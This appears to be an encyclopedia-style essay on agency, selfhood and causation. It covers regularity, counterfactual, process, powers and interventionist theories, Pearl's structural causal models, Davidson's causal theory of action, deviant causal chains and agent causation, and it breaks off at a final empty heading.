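# Agency, selfhood and causation in philosophy and artificial intelligence

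## Causes, actions and selves: the basic concepts

Agency is the capacity to act. Selfhood is being a single subject that lasts through time and can regard itself as such. Causation is the relation between a cause and its effect. Philosophers tend to study the three together because to act is to bring something about, so what counts as an agent, and which events are its own actions, depends partly on what causation is. These questions also arise in artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers use causal models to decide whether a program is an agent, and people disagree about whether its behaviour originates in the program or in those who built it.

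Discussions of agency usually start by comparing two cases. In the first, a woman raises her arm to stop a taxi. In the second, her arm rises in the same way because a doctor pulls a wire tied to her wrist. A film of the arm alone might look identical in both cases, but the first movement is something she does and the second is something that happens to her. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it.

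One answer to this puzzle is causal. The movement is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie outside it, most obviously in its cause. The doctor's wire pulled the arm up in the first case, while in front of the taxi the cause was a desire, an intention or the woman herself. The most widely held version of this answer is that the agent's mental states cause the action. This view goes back to Donald Davidson, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* treats it as the standard theory.

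Some philosophers reject the question of what more there is to raising an arm than the arm's movement. According to *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022), Wittgenstein gave the question to an imagined opponent and rejected it because it rests on what Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. Ryle's example was a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is. If raising an arm is related to the arm's movement roughly as the university is related to its buildings, there is no missing ingredient for a theory of causation to supply.

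### Five theories of causation

"Her intention caused her arm to go up" can mean different things, depending on what one takes a cause to be. Most modern theories of causation respond to David Hume. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* recounts his eighteenth-century argument that people repeatedly experience one event following another, but never experience a necessity connecting them.

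Regularity theorists build on Hume's description. They hold that one event causes another when events like the first are always followed by events like the second. Few events are followed so reliably by the same effect, since an intention to raise an arm produces no movement if the arm is numb. John Stuart Mill therefore took the cause, strictly speaking, to be the whole set of conditions that suffices for the effect. J. L. Mackie later allowed a part of such a set to count as a cause, so long as the rest would not suffice without it. On this view, the woman causes her movement when her intention, her healthy nerves, her free arm and other conditions form a combination that such movements always follow, and causation involves nothing beyond this regularity. The standing difficulty is that two effects of one cause also regularly occur together. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm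 because low air pressure produces both, and a felt decision might likewise precede a movement because some earlier process in the brain produces both. Mackie could answer that storms also occur where there is no barometer, but this answer makes the theory much less simple than Hume's observation.

David Lewis's 1973 theory starts from a different idea, that the effect would not have happened without the cause. On this counterfactual theory, *c* causes *e* when a chain of such dependences leads from *c* to *e*. The woman causes her arm to rise if it would have stayed down had she not decided to raise it. But if the doctor was ready to pull the wire in case she did nothing, her arm would have gone up anyway, even though she is the one who raised it. Lewis introduced chains to deal with such backup causes, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the consensus for a long time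 was that he had not succeeded.

Process theorists such as Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe hold that a cause is connected to its effect by a physical process, continuous in space and time, that carries energy, momentum or some other conserved quantity from one to the other. Other theorists look instead for a mechanism, meaning organised parts that work together to produce the effect. On a process theory, an agent causes a movement if a suitable process runs from her brain through her nerves to the muscle. This works well for raising an arm but badly for omissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out that a gardener who fails to water a plant transfers nothing to it, so on a simple process theory his failure does not cause the plant's death. Anyone who wants to count people as agents in what they fail to do has to add something to the theory.

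Defenders of powers, such as Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum, hold that things have dispositions that are basic features of the world, not summaries of what usually happens. Salt has the power to dissolve in water, and causing is the exercise of such powers. The woman causes her arm to rise by exercising a power. On this view it is natural to call a thing the cause, since powers belong to things such as salt and people more than to events. A sceptic will ask what the power to raise her arm adds to the fact that she raises it in the right circumstances.

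The interventionist theory, which James Woodward has done most to defend in philosophy, ties causation to what would happen under an ideal manipulation. According to Woodward (2007), X causes Y if and only if there are possible interventions that change X such that, if they and no others took place, X and Y would vary together. The woman's intention causes her movement if switching the intention from "raise" to "keep still", while disturbing nothing else, would mean that her arm stayed down. Omissions also count as causes, because whether the plant lives changes with whether the gardener waters it. An intervention is itself a kind of cause, so the theory can't be used to explain causation to someone who lacks the concept, and Woodward doesn't claim that it can. The theory treats causes as variables, which can take different values. The woman's intention is a variable, and so is whether she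 is present, but the woman herself is not. A philosopher who holds that she herself is the cause must therefore explain what about her an intervention would change.

### Observing and intervening

Interventionists have a mathematical tool, the structural causal model, to which the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave its most influential treatment. It consists of a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. In the notation of Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, each equation has the form

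X_i = f_i(X_1, …, X_{i−1}, E_i)

where E_i stands for whatever affects X_i from outside the model. One can draw the same model as a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

Suppose a cabin with a thermometer on the wall is warm on 30 days in 100. The thermometer reads high on every warm day, and on 5 per cent of the cold days its needle sticks at high. The equation for the reading sets it to high if the cabin is warm or the needle has stuck, and to low otherwise. The graph has an arrow from the cabin's warmth to the reading and none going back.

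A visitor who looks at the wall and sees a high reading has learned something about the room. High readings occur on 33.5 days in 100, of which 30 are warm, so

P(room warm | reading high) = 30 / 33.5 ≈ 0.90

Now the visitor holds a lit match to the bulb of the thermometer. The reading goes up, and the room is no likelier to be warm than on any other day:

P(room warm | do(reading high)) = P(room warm) = 0.30

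Pearl's "do" marks an intervention: something outside the system has set the variable, so its usual causes no longer affect it. To represent the match, one replaces the equation for the reading with "reading = high" and leaves the rest of the model alone. This removes the arrow into the reading from the graph. Before the match, the joint probability of a state of the room and a reading is P(room) × P(reading | room). The match changes the second factor to 1 for a high reading and 0 for any other, and leaves P(room) unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that an observed value is evidence about its causes and their other effects because it came about in the normal way. A forced value does not provide this evidence.

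Lighting the stove, by contrast, raises the probability of a high reading from 0.335 on an ordinary day to P(reading high | do(room warm)) = 1. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on smart homes, gives a similar asymmetry for a heater. Forcing the temperature to 20 leaves the probabilities for the heater unchanged, while forcing the heater to "high" changes those for the temperature. Interventions can therefore show which of the two is the cause, which their correlation alone cannot do because it is symmetric.

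Two variables can be correlated even though neither causes the other. If a dish of butter sits under a thermometer, high readings will go with soft butter because the warmth of the room causes both. The warmth is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes one evidence for the other. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof for a simple case, in which a hidden variable U fixes both X and Y and no arrow joins X to Y. Observing that X = 1 makes it certain that U = 1, and hence that Y = 1, but setting X to 1 gives Y the same probabilities as setting X to 0. Experimenters deal with confounders by randomising. If a coin flip decides who takes a drug, education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it. Where nobody can run an experiment, it may be enough to measure the confounder and compare cases in which it has the same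 value. Among days with the same air pressure, for example, a barometer gives no further information about storms.

Not every manipulation is an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability gives Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock's four conditions for one, and the match can fail any of them. First, the match must completely determine the thermometer's reading. Second, it must not warm the room by another route, such as by setting fire to the curtains. Third, the striking of the match and the room's warmth must not share a cause. If a man strikes the match because he wants a fire, and passes it under the thermometer on his way to the stove, high readings and warm rooms will still go together. Fourth, the match must leave the other causes of the room's warmth unchanged. None of these conditions requires a human agent, so a gust of wind could be an intervention,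 and a human act isn't necessarily one just because it is free and deliberate.

A single "do" can also stand for several physical acts. Rischel and Weichwald give the examples of holding a lighter beside the thermometer, putting tape over the needle and installing a new digital display. They argue that it is unrealistic for a model's predictions to ignore which of these took place. Intentions raise a harder version of this problem, since an argument, a drug and an electrode might each change what someone intends but affect quite different things in the process.

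### Type and token causation

"Novocaine numbs the mouth" is a claim about what novocaine does in general, and it does not imply that novocaine numbed a particular patient's mouth this morning. Philosophers call the general relation type causation and the particular one token causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also calls "singular" or "actual" causation. Intentions to raise an arm may generally cause arms to rise, but if a woman intends to raise her arm and a doctor raises it with a wire just before her intention can take effect, her intention did not cause that movement. Predicting what an agent will do mostly requires knowledge of type causation, while judging whether she did something, and whether she deserves blame or credit for it, requires knowledge of token causation.

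The equations of a structural causal model express general dependences. To describe a particular case, one adds the actual values of the variables that the model does not explain. In a deterministic model without loops, these values determine all the others. When some of them are unknown, analyzing the case takes more care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models gives the example of a drug that promotes recovery from a disease and a patient who did not recover. Whether she would have recovered with the drug depends on more than the general recovery rate among treated patients. Her failure to recover makes it less likely that she took the drug and more likely that her immune system is weak, and both bear on what would have happened to her with the drug.

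### Agency and selfhood

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that acts on something else, as acid acts on metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency notes this use but adopts a narrower one, in which agency is the capacity to act intentionally. Simple organisms fall between these two senses, and some philosophers count them as agents even though they may have no mental representations.

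None of this requires a self. A spider that repairs its web does something, but it may not regard itself as the same subject that spun the web yesterday. A completely paralyzed person may remember her past and think of it as hers, though she can do almost nothing except direct her own thoughts. Agency and selfhood are most closely connected in human beings. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives, as a smoker does when he wants to be rid of the desire to smoke. Michael Bratman holds that full-blown agency involves policies about which desires to treat as reasons, and that these policies help to make someone the same agent over time. On Alfred Mele's view, agency requires less than selfhood. He has answered such proposals by saying that a human agent is simply a human being who acts, and that self-government is a further, more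 demanding achievement.

### Four claims of dependence

Four claims connect agency, selfhood and causation, and each makes one of them depend on another.

1. *Acting is a kind of causing.* What separates raising an arm from the arm's going up is what caused the movement. A theory of action then takes on the strengths and weaknesses of the theory of causation beneath it, so that deliberately keeping still, for example, is easy to count as acting for an interventionist and hard for a process theorist.

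2. *The self is the cause.* When the doctor's pull makes the arm rise, one event causes another. This is event causation, a term that also covers causation by a state of something. Some philosophers hold that in genuine action the cause is the agent, as a thing and not an event, and that no account in terms of events can replace this one. They call it agent causation.

3. *The idea of cause comes from acting.* People learn what it is to bring something about by doing things and getting results, and they extend the idea from there to tides and earthquakes. Interventionists doubt that human action deserves this special place.

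4. *Having a self requires separating what one causes from what one observes.* When a person turns her head, the scene sweeps across her eyes much as it would if the room were turning. A creature that could never tell the two apart would have no way to mark off itself from its surroundings. It would be in the position of a visitor who holds the match to the thermometer and concludes that the room is warm.

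These claims constrain one another. A philosopher who explains acting as a kind of causing, and then explains causing in terms of acting, is reasoning in a circle, unless one explanation is about what an action is and the other is about how people come to think in terms of causes. Similarly, the claim that the self causes actions is hard to reconcile with the claim that a creature comes to have a self only by learning which events it causes. If both are true, the creature must already cause events before it has the self that is supposed to cause its actions.

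## Actions as effects of mental states

In the 1950s most philosophers of action thought that a person's reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gives a cause of his kneeling. Davidson did most to end this consensus with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001). He argued that explaining an action by the agent's reason means giving the action's cause. This view is the standard theory of action, also called the event-causal theory.

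### Reasons as causes

In Davidson's account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that what one is doing is an action of that kind. The attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing urge. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. The attitude need not be a judgement that the action is worthwhile. Davidson imagined someone with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never thinks, even as he gives in, that it is worth doing.

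A desire and a belief that fit together in this way show what the agent saw in the action. Davidson's opponents, such as A. I. Melden, thought an explanation by reasons needed to do nothing more. We understand why a driver raises his arm when we learn that he is signalling a turn, because we can then relate the movement to his aims and the rules of the road. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose the woman in the street wants a taxi and knows that raising her arm will stop one, but raises it only to wave to a friend. Her wish for a taxi fits the movement but does not explain it. For Davidson, "she raised her arm because she wanted a taxi" adds to "she raised her arm and she wanted a taxi" the claim that the wish caused the movement.

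The argument is more a challenge than a proof. Davidson wrote that the best argument for a causal scheme was that it alone promised to explain how reasons and actions are connected, in the absence of a satisfactory alternative. Non-causal theorists have since proposed that the reason for which someone acts depends on the goal she is aiming at. But in one of Davidson's examples, you poison Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and you may be wrong about which motive made you do it. If you can be wrong, your own view of your goal does not settle which motive you acted on. Asking what you would have done without one of the motives does not settle it either, since the other might have been enough. A non-causal theorist can say that your real goal was hidden from you, but then has to explain what makes it the real one.

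Several objections to treating reasons as causes concerned the nature of causes. One was that desires and beliefs are states, whereas causes are events. Davidson answered that a state such as a structural defect can cause a bridge to collapse, and that there is usually an event as well, such as a driver noticing that his turn is coming up. Another objection was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, while a desire to turn on the light is by definition a desire for that action. Davidson replied that logical relations hold between descriptions and causal relations between events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic, but the fire and its cause are still separate events.

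A third objection came from Hume's view that causal claims imply generalisations. There is no strict law that people who are threatened do as they are told. Davidson agreed, but he thought that a causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events under some description. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody looks for a law about events reported on those pages. The law that covers a desire and an action might likewise be neurological or physical. The theory therefore does not need laws of psychology, but it leaves open whether the fact that the cause was a desire makes any difference to the effect.

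### One movement, many descriptions

People also do things unintentionally, and the theory has to count some of these as actions. In "Agency" (1971), Davidson compared three ways a man might spill his coffee. He may spill it on purpose, spill it on purpose thinking it is tea, or spill it because someone jiggles his hand. The spilling is his action in the first two cases but not in the third. In the second case, he spills the coffee unintentionally, but he intentionally spills what is in his cup, and these are the same event. Davidson's criterion is therefore that a person is the agent of an event if and only if he did it intentionally under some description. An officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, believing it to be the *Tirpitz*, is the agent of the sinking of the *Bismarck*.

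Davidson applied the same idea to the question of how much an agent does. Suppose a queen moves her hand, emptying a vial of poison into the king's ear and so killing him. Davidson held that she performs only one action, because once she has moved her hand, nothing is left for her to do. "She killed the king" describes that movement by one of its effects. Davidson concluded that "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature", though he later added that the sentence was misleading out of context. Event causation thus explains why the king's death is the queen's doing, but it does not explain in the same way why the movement of her hand is her doing, because she did nothing else to cause it. Davidson looked for an explanation of this that did not mention intention, but gave up.

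### From desires to intentions

In 1963 Davidson thought that his theory of action did not need to treat intentions separately. He took "He went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother" to redescribe the churchgoing in terms of the man's reason, without referring to any further state. But a man may intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it, which leaves no action to redescribe. By 1978 Davidson regarded intending as the basic notion. He had also noticed that people can have reasons for an action and not act on them, because they fail to connect what they want with their belief about the best way to get it.

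Bratman, in 1987, and Mele, in 1992, treated intentions as mental states that do not reduce to desires and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this is now the usual view among philosophers of action. A woman can want to spend Friday in Paris and also want to spend it at home. If she intends to go to Paris, she has settled the question, so she can book a train and turn down an invitation. Mele takes the content of an intention to be a plan, which may be as simple as raising a finger or may include all the steps by which the agent means to reach her goal. On the revised theory, a movement is an intentional action when a suitable intention causes and guides it in the right way.

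### Deviant causal chains

Philosophers have found it very hard to say how mental states must cause a movement for it to be an intentional action. In Davidson's 1973 example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go, and they cause his hand to open, but he does not let go intentionally. Adding that the desire and belief first cause a further desire to loosen his hold would not help, because that desire could also unnerve him. Adding an intention does not solve the problem either, because the climber might decide to let go in a moment, and horror at his own decision might open his hand at once.

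In such cases, the deviation occurs between the mental state and the movement, and philosophers call it basic deviance. In consequential deviance, it occurs after the movement. For example, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fires the gun intentionally but does not kill the victim intentionally. Requiring that the result come about roughly as the agent planned resolves many such cases. This requirement helps less with the climber, since people who let go of a rope do not usually plan how their decision will move their fingers. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causation, and Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, still thought deviant chains were perhaps the most daunting problem for any causal theory.

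A simple repair is to require proximate causation, in which the intention produces the movement without anything like a bout of nervousness in between. The theorist then has to say which intermediate events are allowed, since every intention works through events in the brain, nerves and muscles. Ruling out only nervousness would describe the example without giving a general rule.

Guidance is more promising. A man who lets go of a rope on purpose can open his fingers slowly, or close them again if his companion finds a foothold, but the unnerved climber can do neither. Some actions, such as flicking a switch, are too quick to correct, so it must be enough that the agent was in a position to intervene. The theorist must then explain what being in that position consists in, without assuming an agent who does the guiding.

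Others require the movement to be sensitive to the content of the intention. If the climber had intended to release the rope with two fingers, panic would still have opened his whole hand. This requirement improves on a crude interventionist test that only changes his intention from "let go" to "hold on". With that change, he does not panic and his hand stays closed, so the intention counts as a cause of the loosening even in the deviant case. Only finer changes to the intention show that the movement does not follow its details. Sensitivity may still not be enough. Suppose the woman's arm is paralysed, and a doctor reads her intentions from a brain scan and pulls the wire so that her arm moves exactly as she intends. Arguably, the doctor is the one raising it.

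None of the published repairs has won general agreement. In *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) thinks this is because they don't explain control. His own account starts from the match between what an agent does and the plan in her intention. A good match can be luck, as when Frankie, a hopeless batter, shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run and hits one. He lacks the ability to do it again if the ball comes in an inch higher or a mile an hour faster. Shepherd therefore measures an agent's control by how often she would succeed over a large set of possible circumstances in which she has the same intention and tries to carry it out. If Bill hits the bullseye in 11 cases out of 100 and comes within an inch of it in 46, his control is 0.11 at the first level of accuracy and 0.46 at the second.

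Shepherd uses this measure to define non-deviant causation. Two conditions must hold:

- The behaviour matches the intention to a degree that is within the agent's normal range, over a large and well-selected set of circumstances that includes the actual one.
- The behaviour comes about through the causal pathways that normally produce the agent's successes at that level in those circumstances.

"Normal" here is a statistical term. Shepherd applies the definition to a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, but is so upset by his intention that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over. A shaking hand seldom hits the glass, so this case counts as deviant.

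The same result applies to the climber who has decided to let go. He meets the first condition, because opening his hand is well within his normal range. But he fails the second, because he normally lets go of things by controlling his fingers, not through panic.

A more nervous climber is harder to classify. Suppose that whenever he decides to drop someone from a height, panic opens his hand before he can do it himself. If the set of circumstances contains only cases like these, panic is the normal pathway, and the definition counts the loosening of his grip as non-deviant. Adding many cases in which he stands on the ground with a sack on the rope makes panic abnormal, and the loosening then counts as deviant. The classification therefore depends on which set is well selected. For Shepherd, a well-selected set is one that gives an interesting measure of the agent's control, which comes close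 to assuming what the account is supposed to explain.

Some philosophers conclude that intentional action cannot be analysed into a mental state, a movement and a causal link between them. Yair Levy takes it to be primitive and describes intentional actions as movements we can continue or stop at will. Bonicalzi and Haggard object that this does not explain where the control comes from. The climber could not have stopped his hand from opening, but a causal theorist will still want to know what he lacked that would have let him stop it.

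### The missing agent

Even if someone found the right kind of causal chain, running from desires and beliefs through an intention to a movement, one might still ask what the agent does. Melden complained that a causal theory makes the agent a helpless victim of what occurs in him. Davidson thought this complaint assumed that every cause needs a causer. On that assumption, either the agent causes the causes of his action, which leads to a regress, or he does not and is a victim. Davidson denied that these are the only options, because some causes have no agents, including the states that make a movement an intentional action.

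Davidson also thought that agent causation does not help explain how an agent is related to her action. If the agent's causing a movement is a separate event from the movement, it is either an earlier action, which also needs explaining, or a kind of causing that is not something she does, which is more obscure than action itself. If it is not a separate event, saying that she caused the movement adds nothing to saying that she made it.

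J. David Velleman also rejected irreducible agent causation, but in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) he argued that the standard theory leaves something out. In his example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies grow sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his replies. Desires led to an intention and the intention led to behaviour, as the theory requires, yet the man may feel that his resentment was speaking and that he was not. Velleman argued that an agent can disown the attitudes that move him, so those attitudes do not "add up to the agent's being involved". This worry is narrower than the one behind the exclusion argument, which threatens to leave a whole person with no causal role at all, because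 Velleman thought that the agent takes part in some actions and is missing from others.

He was building on Frankfurt, who held that a person identifies with a desire when she wants to have it and wants it to move her to act. An addict who takes the drug while wishing that the craving had no power over him has not identified with the craving. The problem is that the wish is also a desire. If the addict can disown the craving, he can apparently disown the wish too, and a third desire in favour of the wish would raise the same question.

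Velleman tried to stop this regress by asking what an agent does that her separate motives do not. She steps back from them, considers which gives her the better reason to act, and reinforces that motive. Functionally speaking, the agent would then be whatever state in her plays this role, and Velleman proposed that it is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire is especially hard to disown because someone who asks whether she has good reason to reject it is already acting from it.

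Bratman, writing in 2000 and 2001, agreed that the standard theory does not explain self-government, but he did not think that explaining it requires an attitude the agent cannot disown. He appealed to the agent's policies about their own desires. A former smoker may have a policy of giving his cravings no weight when he decides what to do. Bratman held that such a policy can count as the smoker's own standpoint, even though he can revise it, because it persists from month to month and ties together his plans at different times. A single wish not to crave cigarettes could not do this, because it might be gone by evening.

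Mele replied in 2003 that the whole search is misguided. Agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things, so a desire can be the agent only as a figure of speech. The man who quarrels with his friend does take part in the quarrel, though badly and without understanding what he is doing, and Mele suggested that "the shrinking agent" is a better name for the problem. The standard theory is about acting intentionally, which in Mele's view requires much less than governing oneself. Davidson had allowed for this kind of conflict in 1969, when he argued that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent thinks best. Mele seems to be right if the question is how intentional action differs from mere movement, since the angry man's replies are plainly things he does.

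In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby draws a more radical conclusion from Velleman's problem. She thinks we should recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits rather than look for her among the workings of the mind, and that this means rejecting the standard theory and the naturalistic assumptions behind it. Mele can agree that the agent is a human being and not something inside one, but he and Hornsby disagree about whether it is enough for action that a human being's states cause her movements in the right way.

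### Selves without a separate cause

On the event-causal theory, no self causes actions in addition to what happens in the agent. "She caused her arm to rise" is true because some of her states and changes in them caused it to rise. The theory still allows two accounts of the self. For Velleman and Bratman, certain attitudes play the role of the self, and how fully a person is involved in what she does depends on whether those attitudes are active. She could then be absent from some of her own behaviour, and a creature that acts on its desires but never weighs them would be an agent without a self of this kind. For Mele, there is only the whole human being, who is present in every action, good or bad.

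But the climber's desire and belief also belong to the whole human being, and they cause his hand to open, yet he does not let go intentionally. So it isn't enough that the states belong to the organism that moves. If the agent is just the human being who acts, only the right kind of causation distinguishes what he does from what happens to him, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that kind is.

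## The agent as the cause of its own actions

Defenders of agent causation think that the agent herself is a cause of what she does, so the search for the right chain of mental states is misguided. Most of them are libertarians, who believe that people have free will but could not have it under determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. A few, such as Ned Markosian, are compatibilists, who think that free will is compatible with determinism.

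### Causing oneself, one's actions and one's character

Agent causation is a kind of self-causation, but philosophers have also used that name for two other things, one of which is a thing causing its own existence. Baruch Spinoza began his *Ethics* (1677) by defining a cause of itself (*causa sui* in Latin) as something whose essence involves existence. He believed there was only one such thing, God or Nature, and that it exists because of what it is. He didn't think people cause themselves, and he held that every human decision has a cause, which has another cause, and so on without end.

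Causing one's own action is less mysterious than causing one's own existence, because a woman who raises her arm already exists when she does so. Causing one's own character is harder to classify. A shy man may join a choir to become less shy, and it may work. This is not paradoxical, because he uses the character he has to change part of it. A problem arises if someone claims that he made all of the character he acts from, including whatever made him want to change.

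The objections about regress, timing and replayed choices concern whether an agent can cause its own actions. Galen Strawson's Basic Argument concerns whether an agent can cause its own character, although he states it in terms of *causa sui* (cause of itself). Agent-causal theorists do not claim that anyone causes their own existence, so they can agree with Strawson that nothing does.

### From Aristotle to Chisholm

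In the *Physics*, Aristotle described a man who moves his hand, which moves a staff, which moves a stone. He called animals self-movers because their movements begin in them. But he also divided a self-mover into a part that causes movement and a part that is moved, and he thought that an animal moves because of something it desires. An event-causal theorist could accept much of this.

Thomas Reid's view was closer to the modern one. In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he described an agent as a being with power over the determinations of its own will, and thought that only beings with a will are causes in the strict sense. Motives influence such a being but do not compel it. An ancient author had praised Cato by saying that he was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid replied that this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was.

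Roderick Chisholm revived the theory in his 1964 lecture *Human Freedom and the Self*. He argued that if a man is responsible for shooting someone, he had the power not to shoot, so no event outside his power can have caused him to do it. The cause cannot be a second man forcing the shooter's finger on the trigger, or the shooter's own beliefs and desires, unless he is responsible for having them. Chisholm compared a weak-willed man in a flood of desire to a badly built dam in a flood of water. But if nothing caused the shot, nobody is responsible for it. The remaining possibility is that the man himself caused at least one of the events in his act, and that no other event caused it.

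Compatibilists such as G. E. Moore answered the first part of this argument by taking "he could have done otherwise" to mean that he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to, which can be true even under determinism. Chisholm objected that this can also be true of a man who could not have chosen otherwise, and who therefore could not have done otherwise. A compatibilist can still deny that an act is outside a man's power just because his own desires caused it, since acting from those desires may be how he exercises that power.

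Chisholm held that the man causes one of the events in his brain, and that other events cause the rest of the chain. Events in the brain move the muscles, the muscles move the hand, and the staff's motion causes the stone's motion. The man may not know that he has a brain, but Chisholm argued that people make many things happen without doing them in the ordinary sense. Someone who picks up a staff also moves air particles and frees some blades of grass from the staff's weight. On this account, "each of us, when we act, is a prime mover unmoved", a description that philosophers had usually reserved for God.

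Chisholm therefore thought that a description of a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings never implies what that person will try to do. He still wanted motives to have some influence. He imagined an official who would never ask for a bribe but could not bring himself to refuse $10,000 that someone was already leaving behind his garage. The official's greed inclines him to bring the bribe about without making him do it. But this example describes what the official can and cannot resist, and does not explain what it is to act on a desire that one could have resisted.

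### Agents and their reasons

Timothy O'Connor has tried to explain this without making reasons into causes. In his account, a decision consists in the agent's causing herself to have an intention. Suppose the woman wants a taxi and decides to raise her arm. Her desire explains the decision if two conditions hold:

- She already had the desire and believed that raising her arm would help to satisfy it.
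- The intention that she causes is an intention to raise her arm here and now in order to satisfy that desire.

On O'Connor's account, a desire does not have to cause anything to explain a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* raises two problems for this account. First, people sometimes decide for many reasons at once, and it is implausible that every one of them appears in the content of the intention. Second, the account treats decisions differently from other events. If lightning starts a fire in dry brush, the dryness explains why the lightning did so only if it helped to cause something. O'Connor has to say why a desire does not have to meet the same condition. Davidson's challenge returns, because the woman's desire for a taxi could be present and fit what she intends without being what moved her.

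Randolph Clarke avoids this problem by letting the agent and her reasons cause the action together. In his example, Leo is deciding whether to lie. He sees reasons to lie and reasons to tell the truth, and each set has some chance of causing the corresponding decision. But by a law of nature, neither decision will occur unless Leo causes it. When he decides to tell the truth, he and his reasons for doing so both cause the decision. Clarke can then explain acting for a reason as the standard theory does, while keeping Leo as a source of the decision that no earlier event determined.

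Both philosophers have tried to make agent causation look less exceptional. O'Connor questions its connection with mind-body dualism in *Dualist and agent-causal theories*, and he has argued with Jonathan Jacobs that all causation is fundamentally causation by things. On this view, when water dissolves sugar, the water is the basic cause, and a person who acts is also a thing exercising its powers. But then an electron may also determine what it does without anything determining it to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free agent may differ from an electron in having purposes rather than in being an ultimate source.

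Helen Steward begins with animals that move themselves. As van Miltenburg and Ometto (2016) explain in *The libertarian predicament*, she thinks that an animal's movement is up to it only if the animal settles whether the movement happens. She argues that determinism would rule out all action, not just free action, because nobody can settle what the distant past has already settled. She also allows events to play a causal role. In her view, the agent monitors and controls the whole process of acting rather than giving it a push at the start. This requires a whole animal to be able to control its own parts.

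### What causes the agent's causing?

Reid held that a power produces nothing until its owner exerts it. If the exertion is an event, something must cause it. If the cause is an earlier event, event causation returns, and if it is an earlier exertion by the agent, that exertion needs another before it, and so on. The same problem arises in Davidson's dilemma that the agent's causing either needs its own explanation or adds nothing.

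Chisholm denied that there is a separate event. The man caused an event in his brain, but there was nothing he did to cause it, and nothing caused him to cause it. This stops the regress, but it makes it hard to say how his causing the brain event differs from the event simply happening. Chisholm answered that in one case the man caused it and in the other he did not. He thought event causation has the same problem, because all one can say about the difference between A's causing B and B's merely following A is that A caused B.

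That comparison works if causation is a basic relation that nobody can analyse. But counterfactual and interventionist theorists can say more about events, because they can describe how B depends on A. They can't easily say anything similar about the man, because the brain event would not have occurred without him, whether he caused it or it just happened in him. In a 1995 essay Chisholm gave up the claim that agent causation is irreducible and described it as a subspecies of event causation.

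Other agent-causal theorists can still treat causation as primitive, as many defenders of powers do. They can add that a person, unlike an event, cannot be an effect, so it makes no sense to ask what caused her as one asks what caused a spark. But her causing the movement at a particular time seems to be something that happened, and one can sensibly ask why it did.

### Why now?

In a lecture reprinted in *Ethics and the History of Philosophy* (1952), C. D. Broad asked how an agent could explain why an action happens when it does. A woman has been standing in the street since ten o'clock, for example, and her arm goes up at a quarter past. If the whole cause is the woman, and not any change in her, then the whole cause was already there at ten. The striking of a match can explain why a flame appeared when it did because the striking also happened at a particular time. Broad could not see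 how something that merely persists could explain the timing of an event.

One could reply that the woman chose when to act. O'Connor's account allows for this, since the intention she causes is an intention to act "here and now". But she also formed that intention at a particular time, and Broad could ask why she formed it then.

Clarke can better explain the timing of an action, because in his account events are also causes. A taxi came round the corner at a quarter past ten, and seeing it gave her a reason to raise her arm. Causal pluralists, who count both things and events as basic causes, can give the same answer, since they hold that a thing causes something only when a change in it does. However, her seeing the taxi is an event, so an event-causal theorist can explain the timing in exactly the same way.

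A defender of the agent as sole cause could reply that Broad asks for too much. If a radium atom decays at noon, physicists can give the probability of its decaying in that minute but do not identify an event that made it decay then. Similarly, perhaps the taxi's arrival gave the woman a few seconds in which to act, and nothing further explains why she acted in the third second and not the fourth. This reply seems reasonable if only the exact moment is unexplained. But without the taxi, or some similar event, the theory would leave a quarter of an hour unexplained.

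### The replayed choice

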